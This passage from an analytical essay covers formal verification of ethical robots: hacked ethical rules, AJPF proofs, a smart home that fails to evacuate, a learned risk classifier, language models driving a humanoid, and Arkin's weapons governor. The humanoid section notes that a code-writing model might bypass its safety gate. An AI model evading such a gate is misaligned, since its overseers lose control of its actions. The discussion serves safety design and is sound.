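Vanderelst and Winfield did not find this surprising, because a robot needs the same predictions to harm someone as to help them. In the 2016 preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, they still advocated ethical robots, as long as legislation prevented misuse. By 2018 they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. In a 2018 Robohub article, *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield wrote that he no longer thought, as he had two years earlier, that the benefits outweighed the risks.

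"The Dark Side of Ethical Robots" warns about manufacturers who build in unethical behaviour for profit, users or support engineers who choose bad settings, and above all hackers. According to the paper, an explicitly ethical robot's behaviour is concentrated in a few rules, so an attacker could turn a whole fleet of cars into weapons by changing very little. This is a fair concern, although an attacker who can rewrite a car's ethical rules may also be able to rewrite its steering software. The ethical layer would also give the attacker a ready-made prediction of how each action would affect people.

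### Could a proof expose the change?

Vanderelst and Winfield do not consider proofs as a safeguard. A model checker could detect the line of code they changed, but only if it checks the right property. "The robot always selects the action with the highest value" is true of all three versions of the robot, because the aggressive robot also maximises its value. The property has to mention what happens to the person, as in "The robot never points to the wrong button when the person is heading for the correct one."

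The first theorem about the 2015 consequence engine refers to a human falling into the hole, not the score for a fall, so AJPF would find a counterexample if someone put the robot first in the priority order or reversed the sign of every score. The later proofs about the NAO give less protection, because they would still hold if someone reversed the function that compares the person's distances from danger.

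A proof also doesn't cover changes that someone makes after the verification. To guard against such changes, Vanderelst and Winfield suggest encrypting the ethical rules or having the robot authenticate them with a secure server. In a blog post also called *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Winfield describes a server that issues a cryptographic "ethics ticket", which the robot needs to switch on its ethical functions. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that such protection would stop a determined hacker, who might steal the keys.

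When authentication fails, the 2016 preprint proposes disabling the robot, and the 2018 paper proposes letting it continue without explicit ethics. In the hole scenario, the person would probably fall in either case, so an attacker could prevent the rescue just by blocking the robot's connection to the server.

Proofs and secured settings work better together, because the proof can show that one version of the software treats people as intended and authentication can show that the robot is running that version. This doesn't help if a dishonest manufacturer controls both, and Vanderelst and Winfield write that no technical step would reduce that risk. That seems too pessimistic, since a regulator could run the model checker on the manufacturer's code and hold the signing key. Vanderelst and Winfield mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software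 detected a test. A model checker would also explore what the software does outside the test, if the regulator had the complete code and a property that ruled out the cheating.

### The house that stayed dark

Developers could avoid choosing the values themselves by asking the people affected, writing those people's values as explicit rules, and having them sign off the result. Dennis and Fisher hold that such a system would still need verification, even though one might call it correct by construction. They base this on their experience with the smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire in the dark.

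In a simplified version of the model, having the lights on scores −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe scores 10. People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight. If they can see and the house attempts an evacuation, they leave and are safe. Most residents would approve all of these scores and rules. Switching on the lights and evacuating scores 9 in total, so it is clearly worth doing. But the principle of double effect rules out the rescue because the lights, which have a negative score, are a means of escape.

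The developers could not agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then score 0 and the electricity −1. The electricity use would count only as a side effect, because people could still see if the lights used no electricity.

Even this repair may not be enough. Their version of double effect also requires at least one intended consequence to have a positive score. The printed model lists leaving the house as an intended consequence, but gives a positive score only to being safe. In Dennis's slides, leaving the house also scores −1. Under the 2024 paper's conditions, leaving would then be a bad means to safety, so the house would not evacuate people even in daylight. A resident who agreed that having to leave home is a small nuisance would have no reason to expect this.

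The proofs about the NAO robot showed only that its program followed Asimov's laws. Dennis and Fisher therefore want developers to check the rules as well as the program. Developers can test the rules on specific scenarios where they already agree on the right answer, such as a fire in the smart home.

Dennis's slides also suggest "sanity checking" properties, such as legal constraints and overriding safety concerns. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik write that even programs that reason by formal logic may need such checks.

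Scenario checks depend on someone thinking of the right scenario. They also need an agreed answer, which is harder to get if the robot adapts to its users. Dennis and Fisher imagine a system that learns its users' values and rechecks itself against standard scenarios. It would report preferences that seem contrary to "standard ethics", though someone would still have to decide what the standard is.

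### When people disagree

Many dilemmas have no agreed answer. *Machine Ethics*, by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, cites a large survey about driverless cars that found significant cultural differences in whom people would save. It also cites a German rule for unavoidable accidents that prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Read strictly, this rule would forbid the sum used in the 2015 consequence engine, which prefers one person falling to two, but not the engine's earlier version, which counted only the worst outcome. AJPF could verify either version, so it cannot show which is right.

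Experts disagree as well. Winfield and colleagues describe a test in which five ethicists judged the decisions of GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles from examples. Their agreement with the program ranged from 75% to 100%, depending on the type of decision. The most contested question was whether a carer should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind.

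Winfield and colleagues recommend that a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and civil society representatives scrutinise a robot's ethical rules. People would then review every ethical decision the robot makes during a probationary period. This is better than approving the rules once, because the panel sees what they lead to. But a smart home might complete its probation without a fire, so the panel would not see how its rules work in one.

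It is also unclear who should be on the panel, and Dennis lists identifying the stakeholders as an open question. When the aircraft's brakes fail, the people at risk include the pilot of the other aircraft and the worker who has strayed onto the ground beside the runway, but whoever sets the ranking is unlikely to have consulted that worker.

People may not need to agree on everything, however. There are 24 ways to rank the four concerns in the brake-failure case without ties. Under the plan order, the aircraft goes straight on for 14 of these rankings, left for 5 and right for 5. (This count is not from the paper.) A proof that the agent obeys its ranking could succeed for all 24. If the panel agrees that hitting people or a manned aircraft is worse than damaging the agent's own aircraft or the runway lights, only four rankings remain. The aircraft goes left under all four, so the panel's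 other disagreements don't affect this decision.

If something blocked the way to the left, the aircraft would go right, towards the worker, under two of the four rankings and straight on under the other two. A model checker could look for cases where the choice of ranking changes the action by treating the ranking as another input, and the panel could then concentrate on those cases.

Some disagreements leave the agent without a complete ranking. Dennis and colleagues describe an aircraft that is in two contexts at once. Both contexts have the same mildest concern, but each ranks a different concern above it. The agent has no information about which of these two graver concerns is worse, so it cannot compare a plan that violates one with a plan that violates the other.

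### Harms without a score

Bremner and colleagues say that a robot in a home or hospital should respect free will, privacy and dignity, but their own controller uses only distances and waiting times. Blocking someone's path therefore does not count as a harm in itself. If a person is walking to a dangerous machine to switch it off, the robot will try to stop her, and the proofs will confirm that it followed its rules.

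The researchers could not even write the property "the robot does not override an informed choice", because the program has no belief about whether the person is informed. Winfield's NAO experiment with spoken warnings came closer to addressing informed choice.

To score a missing harm, someone has to decide how much it matters. Suppose that stepping into a puddle has a harm score of 1, and the robot can block the person's way without touching her. The robot will keep her out of every puddle if being blocked scores 0, but will let her get her feet wet if it scores 2. At the hole, the same 2 points would raise the harm of blocking her from 4 to 6, which is still less than the harm of a fall. The proof works equally well with or without the extra score.

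The right score may also depend on how frail the person is and, as Winfield and colleagues point out, on whether a nurse is present. They add that robots struggle to perceive risk and context accurately even in controlled settings.

### Is less harm always better?

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who had read his team's paper. She objected that the robot assumes consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. She thought any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so Winfield could claim that the robot attends to "one kind of moral consideration", but not that it chooses the right action all things considered. Winfield agreed that the robot is ethical only in a limited sense. He chose consequences partly because a simulation can estimate them, and found it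 much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue.

Other critics call such robots merely "safety plus". Winfield and colleagues reply that an act is ethical because of the intention behind it, and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. If so, a proof about the software doesn't verify what makes the robot ethical, since those intentions are not in the software.

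The objection about consequentialism does not apply to verification itself, because a model checker can examine any ethical theory that someone can state precisely enough. Dennis and Slavkovik survey programs based on ranked duties, Kant's ethics and double effect, as well as on consequences. But the same action can be right under one theory and wrong under another.

At the hole, the robot bumps into the person to stop her falling. The bump is a small harm and also the means of saving her, so the principle of double effect, as the smart home applied it, would forbid the rescue. That seems wrong, since we accept surgeons cutting patients for the patients' own good.

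But suppose the robot can save her only by knocking a bystander into her path, and that she stops unharmed while the bystander suffers a low-speed collision. Many people would object to using the bystander in this way, and the doctrine of double effect would forbid it. The 2015 engine adds up the harm to all the humans and gets 4 if the robot knocks the bystander over and 10 if it does nothing. It would choose to knock the bystander over, just as it chose to bump into the person herself.

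## Does the method carry over to larger robots and to weapons?

The proofs about ethical robots covered only four actions for the consequence engine and three for the NAO. A larger robot would have more options and more people around it. Because AJPF checks every combination of inputs, each added option or person multiplies the number of cases it must check.

Adding one action to the consequence engine multiplies the number of combinations by 16. The number grows faster for the NAO's decision module because the module compares tasks in pairs. Adding a task to a list of n creates n new pairs, each with 54 possible results, which multiplies the number of combinations by 54ⁿ. Researchers can reduce this number by assuming that each criterion ranks the tasks consistently, but not by enough.

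| Tasks | Pairs | All combinations | Consistent rankings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 | 3 | 157,464 | 13,182 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 10,125,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 45 | 9 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10³⁰ |

(The last column allows ties on the first three criteria but not on the tie-breaker.)

Extra people have a similar effect. The 2015 engine considered falls and collisions for one human and one robot, which gave 16 possible predictions per action. With three humans there would be 256 per action, and four actions would have about 4.3 billion combinations. Verifying the first theorem took almost two hours with 65,536 combinations, so at that rate 4.3 billion would take about 15 years.

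### Proving the comparison once

The properties for the NAO's three laws can avoid this problem because they require the selected task to beat every other task in a separate comparison. A proof for two tasks therefore extends to a list of any length. To rule out coding mistakes that appear only with longer lists, engineers can use a proof tool such as Dafny. It handles loops using an invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass.

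Suppose the program goes through the list, compares each task with the best so far, and keeps the better of the two. The invariant is that the kept task is at least as good as every task examined. If the comparison is transitive, each step preserves the invariant, so at the end the kept task is at least as good as every task on the list, however long it is. The proof would fail for a loop that stopped one item early, because the program would never examine the last task. Transitivity concerns only three tasks at a time, so a single proof of it also works for lists of any length.

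This shortcut works only if the result for two tasks depends on those two tasks alone. A filter that keeps every action whose predicted harm is within a fixed margin of the lowest fails this condition, because adding a third action can lower the minimum and exclude one of the other two. Engineers could still verify such a filter, but they would need a different invariant.

### More parts that can fail

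A bigger robot also has more software outside the decision module. Farrell and colleagues describe a June 2024 workshop where 30 participants discussed 11 case studies, including drones that inspect mines and a system that helps doctors assess emergency patients. They write that most deployed autonomous systems have tight restrictions on their surroundings, their tasks or the people they deal with. The clearest successes are in places like closed factories and warehouses.

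One approach they describe is to give each component an assumption and a guarantee. For an ethical robot, the vision software might guarantee that it reports every person within five metres, and the decision module would assume this. Engineers can then verify each component with whatever technique suits it. How to combine the results is still unresolved, partly because a proof and a set of tests provide different degrees of confidence.

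Suppose that in 100 encounters the robot's cameras miss the person once, its world model misjudges her path five times, and it stumbles twice. If a rescue fails only when some component does, up to eight of the 100 rescues fail. A proof about the decision module rules out a fourth source of failure but does not prevent these failures.

Farrell and colleagues describe a vision system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. Even with a perfectly verified ethical layer, the car would brake for the picture. In a case study on a robot arm for capturing space debris, tests on the physical hardware revealed gaps in requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. The workshop's roadmap estimates that languages for specifying such guarantees are 10 to 20 years away, and that broad acceptance by regulators is more than 20 years away.

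*An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, by Alves, Dennis and Fisher, presents a design for road vehicles in which a separate ethical agent scores plans and sends recommendations to the agent that drives the car. Keeping road users safe and keeping the passengers safe each score 10, and obeying the traffic rules scores 9. If a pedestrian hurries across while the car has a green light, the ethical agent recommends braking. If another car is also close behind, both plans score 10 and the ethical agent hands control to the human driver.

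This handover avoids the need to program an answer to a dilemma, but it may come too late. If the driver needs two seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres first. The driving agent may also reject the ethical agent's recommendation, so a proof about the ethical agent alone would not show that the car brakes. Alves and colleagues left the implementation and the model checking to future work.

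### When a learned model estimates the risk

Simulating every outcome is hard in a cluttered home, so a designer might train a model to estimate the risk instead. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, did this for a simulated robot arm. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The governor gives the model a written description of the arm's next task and calculates a risk score:

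R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

Here p is the model's probability that the task is unsafe, U is its uncertainty (one minus the higher of its two probabilities), and V is the variance of those probabilities. The arm carries out the task if R is below a fixed threshold and otherwise moves to a safe position.

A model checker could easily prove that the arm never starts a task whose score is at or above the threshold, but the classifier made many mistakes in testing.

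| | Classified as acceptable | Classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable tasks | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unsafe tasks | 419 | 866 |

The governor was right about 73% of the time and missed about a third of the unsafe tasks. During training, its error on familiar examples fell while its error on new ones roughly tripled, a sign that it was memorising. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge that it generalises poorly, but they describe it as a conservative safety filter, which is hard to reconcile with the share of unsafe tasks it missed.

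The uncertainty terms don't help either, because with only two classes, U and V depend only on p, and R always rises with p. A threshold on R is therefore equivalent to a threshold on p. For example, R is 0.4 when p is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.4 stops exactly those tasks to which the model assigns at least a 50% probability of being unsafe. The arm will still carry out an unsafe task if the model confidently classifies it as safe.

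A consequence engine can also make wrong predictions, but its errors are easier to trace than a classifier's. An engineer can find and change the line of code that assumes people walk straight, but a classifier has no such line. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, such as that a small change to the input does not alter the output. Farrell and colleagues note that the methods for doing this struggle with large networks and can express only a limited range of properties. This classifier must recognise every dangerous task, but nobody has a formal definition of "dangerous" to check it against.

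### Language models in control of a humanoid

General-purpose language models can now operate a robot directly. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, then attempted ten new scenes, keeping only the files it had written during practice. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. It succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and across all the models only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. The tasks are household and light industrial jobs, and none is about protecting a person.

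Such a robot has no fixed list of candidate actions and no short set of decision rules for AJPF to explore, because the model writes new code as it goes. What engineers could still verify is ordinary software placed between the model and the motors:

- a gate that passes on only commands within set limits on speed and force
- an ethical layer that compares the few actions the model proposes, using predictions from a separate simulator
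- a runtime monitor that replaces a command when an assumption fails
- the connections between these parts, so that no command can reach the motors without passing through the gate

The last item matters more here than it did for the NAO. A model that can write and run code might change or bypass the gate, even by accident, so the gate should run on a computer the model cannot access. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, a "safety shell", in which a BDI agent supervises a learned controller and intercepts unsafe actions. A proof about the shell does not cover the quality of the model's proposals. If all of them are bad, the ethical layer can only choose the least bad or refuse.

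### A governor that can stop an attack

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor was meant to refuse unethical attacks. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues built a prototype in the late 2000s that controlled a simulated armed drone. The US Army Research Office funded the work. They named the governor after James Watt's, which keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out.

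Its rules, called constraints, are of two types. Prohibitions forbid an attack, for example on a hospital or outside the mission area. Obligations require one, for example on an enemy convoy in a designated zone. The governor stores the laws of war in long-term memory, which two people must authorise anyone to change, and each mission's rules of engagement in short-term memory. It permits an attack only if all of the following are true:

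1. The target's identification is certain enough.
2. The attack violates no prohibition.
3. At least one obligation requires it.
4. The expected collateral damage is acceptable for a target of that importance.

If any condition fails, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason. The prototype used a table of hypothetical values for the fourth condition.

| Military necessity | No damage | Low | Medium | High |
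|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

In one demonstration, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The attack software proposed a strike, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb without damaging either building, so it permitted the attack, although people in the taxi might die.

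The second result shows a difference from the consequence engine. The published algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the release point that does the least damage. It considers a weaker weapon only if that damage is unacceptable. In the prototype's invented data, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. Because the governor found the bomb's damage acceptable, it never tested whether a missile would spare the taxi. Preferring the bomb may be defensible, since the missile would probably fail, but it means the governor does not always choose the least harmful attack.

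### What a proof would take as given

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation and did not model check it. The final decision looks easy to verify, however. The property would be:

□(fire → (B identified ∧ ¬B prohibited ∧ B required ∧ B damage_acceptable))

The drone fires only if it believes that it has identified the target, that an obligation requires the attack and that the damage is acceptable, and it doesn't believe that the attack is prohibited. The first three conditions have yes/no answers and the table has 20 entries, so there are 160 combinations, and the governor should permit an attack in 13 of them. Holding fire is a simpler fallback than any the robot at the hole has, because a drone that does nothing kills nobody itself, though it may fail to protect someone.

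The proof would assume the following:

- The target is what the vision software says it is, and the stated certainty is accurate.
- The drone has detected every civilian nearby, including those indoors.
- Its map shows every hospital, school and place of worship.
- The weapon lands where predicted, and the blast has the predicted effects.
- The vision software recognises people who are wounded or surrendering.
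- Someone has rated the target's military importance correctly.
- The constraints express the law completely.

Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption, but thought engineers could eventually satisfy it. That would be difficult. Suppose the vision software correctly flags 99% of combatants and wrongly flags 1% of civilians. In a town with 10 combatants and 990 civilians, it will flag about 10 of each, so half the people it identifies as targets are civilians. The governor could satisfy every constraint and still permit attacks on those civilians.

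### Could such a weapon be more humane than a soldier?

Arkin argues that armed robots should be compared with human soldiers, who sometimes commit war crimes out of fear, anger or revenge. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence. Arkin thinks it should put civilian lives ahead of its own survival. It may also have better sensors, and people could use its logs to expose violations by others. He expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly.

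Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, objects that the laws of war require judgements no robot can make. The principle of distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians. The law defines a civilian mainly as someone who isn't a combatant, which is hard to turn into a program. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep, and an attacker has to understand the situation to tell which. The principle of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sharkey and others point out that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit.

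The governor's table doesn't resolve the objection about proportionality, because people have already decided how much damage each level of importance justifies, and a person still has to rate the target. This may work for a tank column in open desert, but it works less well if the situation changes after the rating, for instance if refugees join the column or the soldiers abandon their tanks.

Formal verification cannot settle the dispute, because the disputed judgements are inputs to the proof. Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers needs evidence about how often each would attack the wrong people, and a simulated drone with invented weapon data doesn't provide it. His governor is most convincing as a veto on attacks near known, fixed places such as hospitals. If commanders would order the same attacks with or without the governor, its veto can only prevent some of them. But if they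 trust the governor enough to let the drone choose targets alone, it could lead to attacks that nobody would otherwise have made.

### What the United States requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It covers armed systems only. It requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, along with realistic tests during development and in operational conditions. These measures must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon:

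- works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt
- completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator for further input
- is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures

"Verification" has a broader meaning in the policy than in the work on AJPF, and engineers can do much of it by testing and inspection. The policy does not call for a mathematical proof or an ethical governor.

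The previous version, from 2012, stated that these measures would "ensure" such results. Scharre (2023), writing for the think tank CNAS, calls the new wording a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, since neither tests nor proofs can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat.

Engineers could use a model checker for part of the second requirement, to try to prove that the weapon doesn't fire without new input from the operator if it believes it is outside the permitted area. An enemy who feeds it false GPS signals could still make it fire in the wrong place, so the first requirement calls for tests against such tricks.

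Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before deployment. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review. Exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Whether a weapon needs the review therefore depends on how officials classify it, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

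Later documents concentrate on testing. DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out procedures for testing autonomous systems in operational and live-fire conditions. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends adversarial testing, continuous testing and runtime assurance, in which software supervises the system while it operates. A runtime monitor with a proved fallback would fit well under runtime assurance.

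There is no public record of a formally verified ethical governor in any fielded weapon. Classified work may exist, but the published evidence consists of Arkin's simulated prototype and proofs about unarmed laboratory robots and simulated aircraft.
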